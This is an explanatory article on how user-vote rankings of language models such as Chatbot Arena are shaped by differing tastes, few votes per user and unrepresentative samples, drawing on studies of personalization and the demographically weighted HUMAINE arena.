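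One study found some evidence that users really differ. It predicted each person's Elo ratings for the models from the topics and style of that person's prompts, and the average error was 35% lower than when using the average ratings for everyone. However, the study tested this on only 18 users, and the design of the prediction model was chosen by its results on those same 18, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

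Most people on Arena vote far less often than these 115. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), an Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The paper cites a proof that if each user votes only once, no one can work out from the votes how good the models are for users on average.

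A vote doesn't record how strongly the user feels, so a model can win most of the votes and still have the lower average rating. Suppose 70% of users each have a 75% chance of preferring model A to model B, and the other 30% have only a 2% chance. On the rating scale, A is 191 points ahead for the larger group and 676 points behind for the smaller one. B therefore leads by about 69 points on average, but A wins 53% of the votes. If everyone votes once, the result looks the same as if every user had a mild preference for A. Repeated votes from the same people would reveal the two groups.

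### How much would a personal ranking help?

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 115,396 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely tastes vary among users as a whole. This avoided the problem of ranking models from a few votes per person. In their statistical model, a user's choice depends on each answer's accuracy, its style and the model that wrote it, and the weight of each factor can vary from user to user. An AI judge scored the accuracy.

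Users' preferences varied a good deal around the average. A user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the answer without. An estimated 46% disliked emojis. About 16% gave no weight to accuracy as scored by the model judge, though some of them may have noticed errors in the judge's scores.

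The researchers then simulated 1,000 users choosing among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of them. Following the overall ranking would still give most of these users a model they liked nearly as much as their own best. When each simulated user got their own best model, its answers beat Gemini's only 55% of the time, counting identical choices as half a win. Among users who switched, the rate would be roughly 60%.

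Choosing the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt raised the win rate to 65%. The chosen models averaged 63 on the mid-2025 Artificial Analysis index, compared with 70 for Gemini, so users' favourite answers often came from models with lower benchmark scores. But generating ten answers from Gemini and picking the one that suited the user best gave about two-thirds of the same gain, so much of it came from having more answers to choose from.

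These results assume that each user's tastes stay the same over time. Arena can link only some battles to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues didn't use those links. They therefore can't distinguish one person who wants a table on Monday and a short paragraph on Tuesday from two people with different tastes. If much of the variation is from day to day, fewer than 53% of real users would need a different model. The researchers also predicted all the win rates from their statistical model and collected no new votes to check them.

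### A sample that resembles the public

Arena's visitors choose to take part, so even their average preference may differ from the public's. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time among people under 35 and 40% of the time among older people. If 80% of a site's voters are under 35, A will win 56% of the votes. If only 30% of the population were under 35, A would win 46% of the votes in that population, and the ranking would reverse. Giving more weight to the site's older voters would correct this.

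*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applied this kind of weighting in an arena called HUMAINE. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants and employs all three of them. The sample covered 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous models, then compared them overall and on four qualities. The researchers estimated a general rating for each of 28 models and an adjustment for each group, then weighted the adjustments to match census data.

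Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best model. The order below it depended on who was voting, especially their age. On average, a model's place in one age group differed from its overall place by 2.8 ranks, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

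Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so noise should have moved the ethnic and political rankings about as much as the age rankings. The larger shift with age is therefore probably real. Arena may have the same problem, since *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found substantial differences between groups of its voters.

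An expert panel could have a similar bias if its members are mostly about the same age. The graduate students in several of the Chatbot Arena studies were probably closer in age to the people who liked Magistral than to those who didn't. Their training might matter more than their age when they check facts, but less when they choose between two friendly, correct answers.

Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers measured. HUMAINE's weights don't cover education, gender or experience with AI, and people who sign up for paid online studies may differ from others of the same age and politics. The sample also represents adults in two countries, who may not resemble a particular product's users. A company whose users are mostly Indian students, for example, would need a different sample.

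Even a representative sample can't judge everything that experts can. When HUMAINE's participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, they called 65% of comparisons a tie, against 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring out these qualities. Someone who spends 15 minutes discussing recipes or football is unlikely to learn whether a model would give dangerous medical advice.
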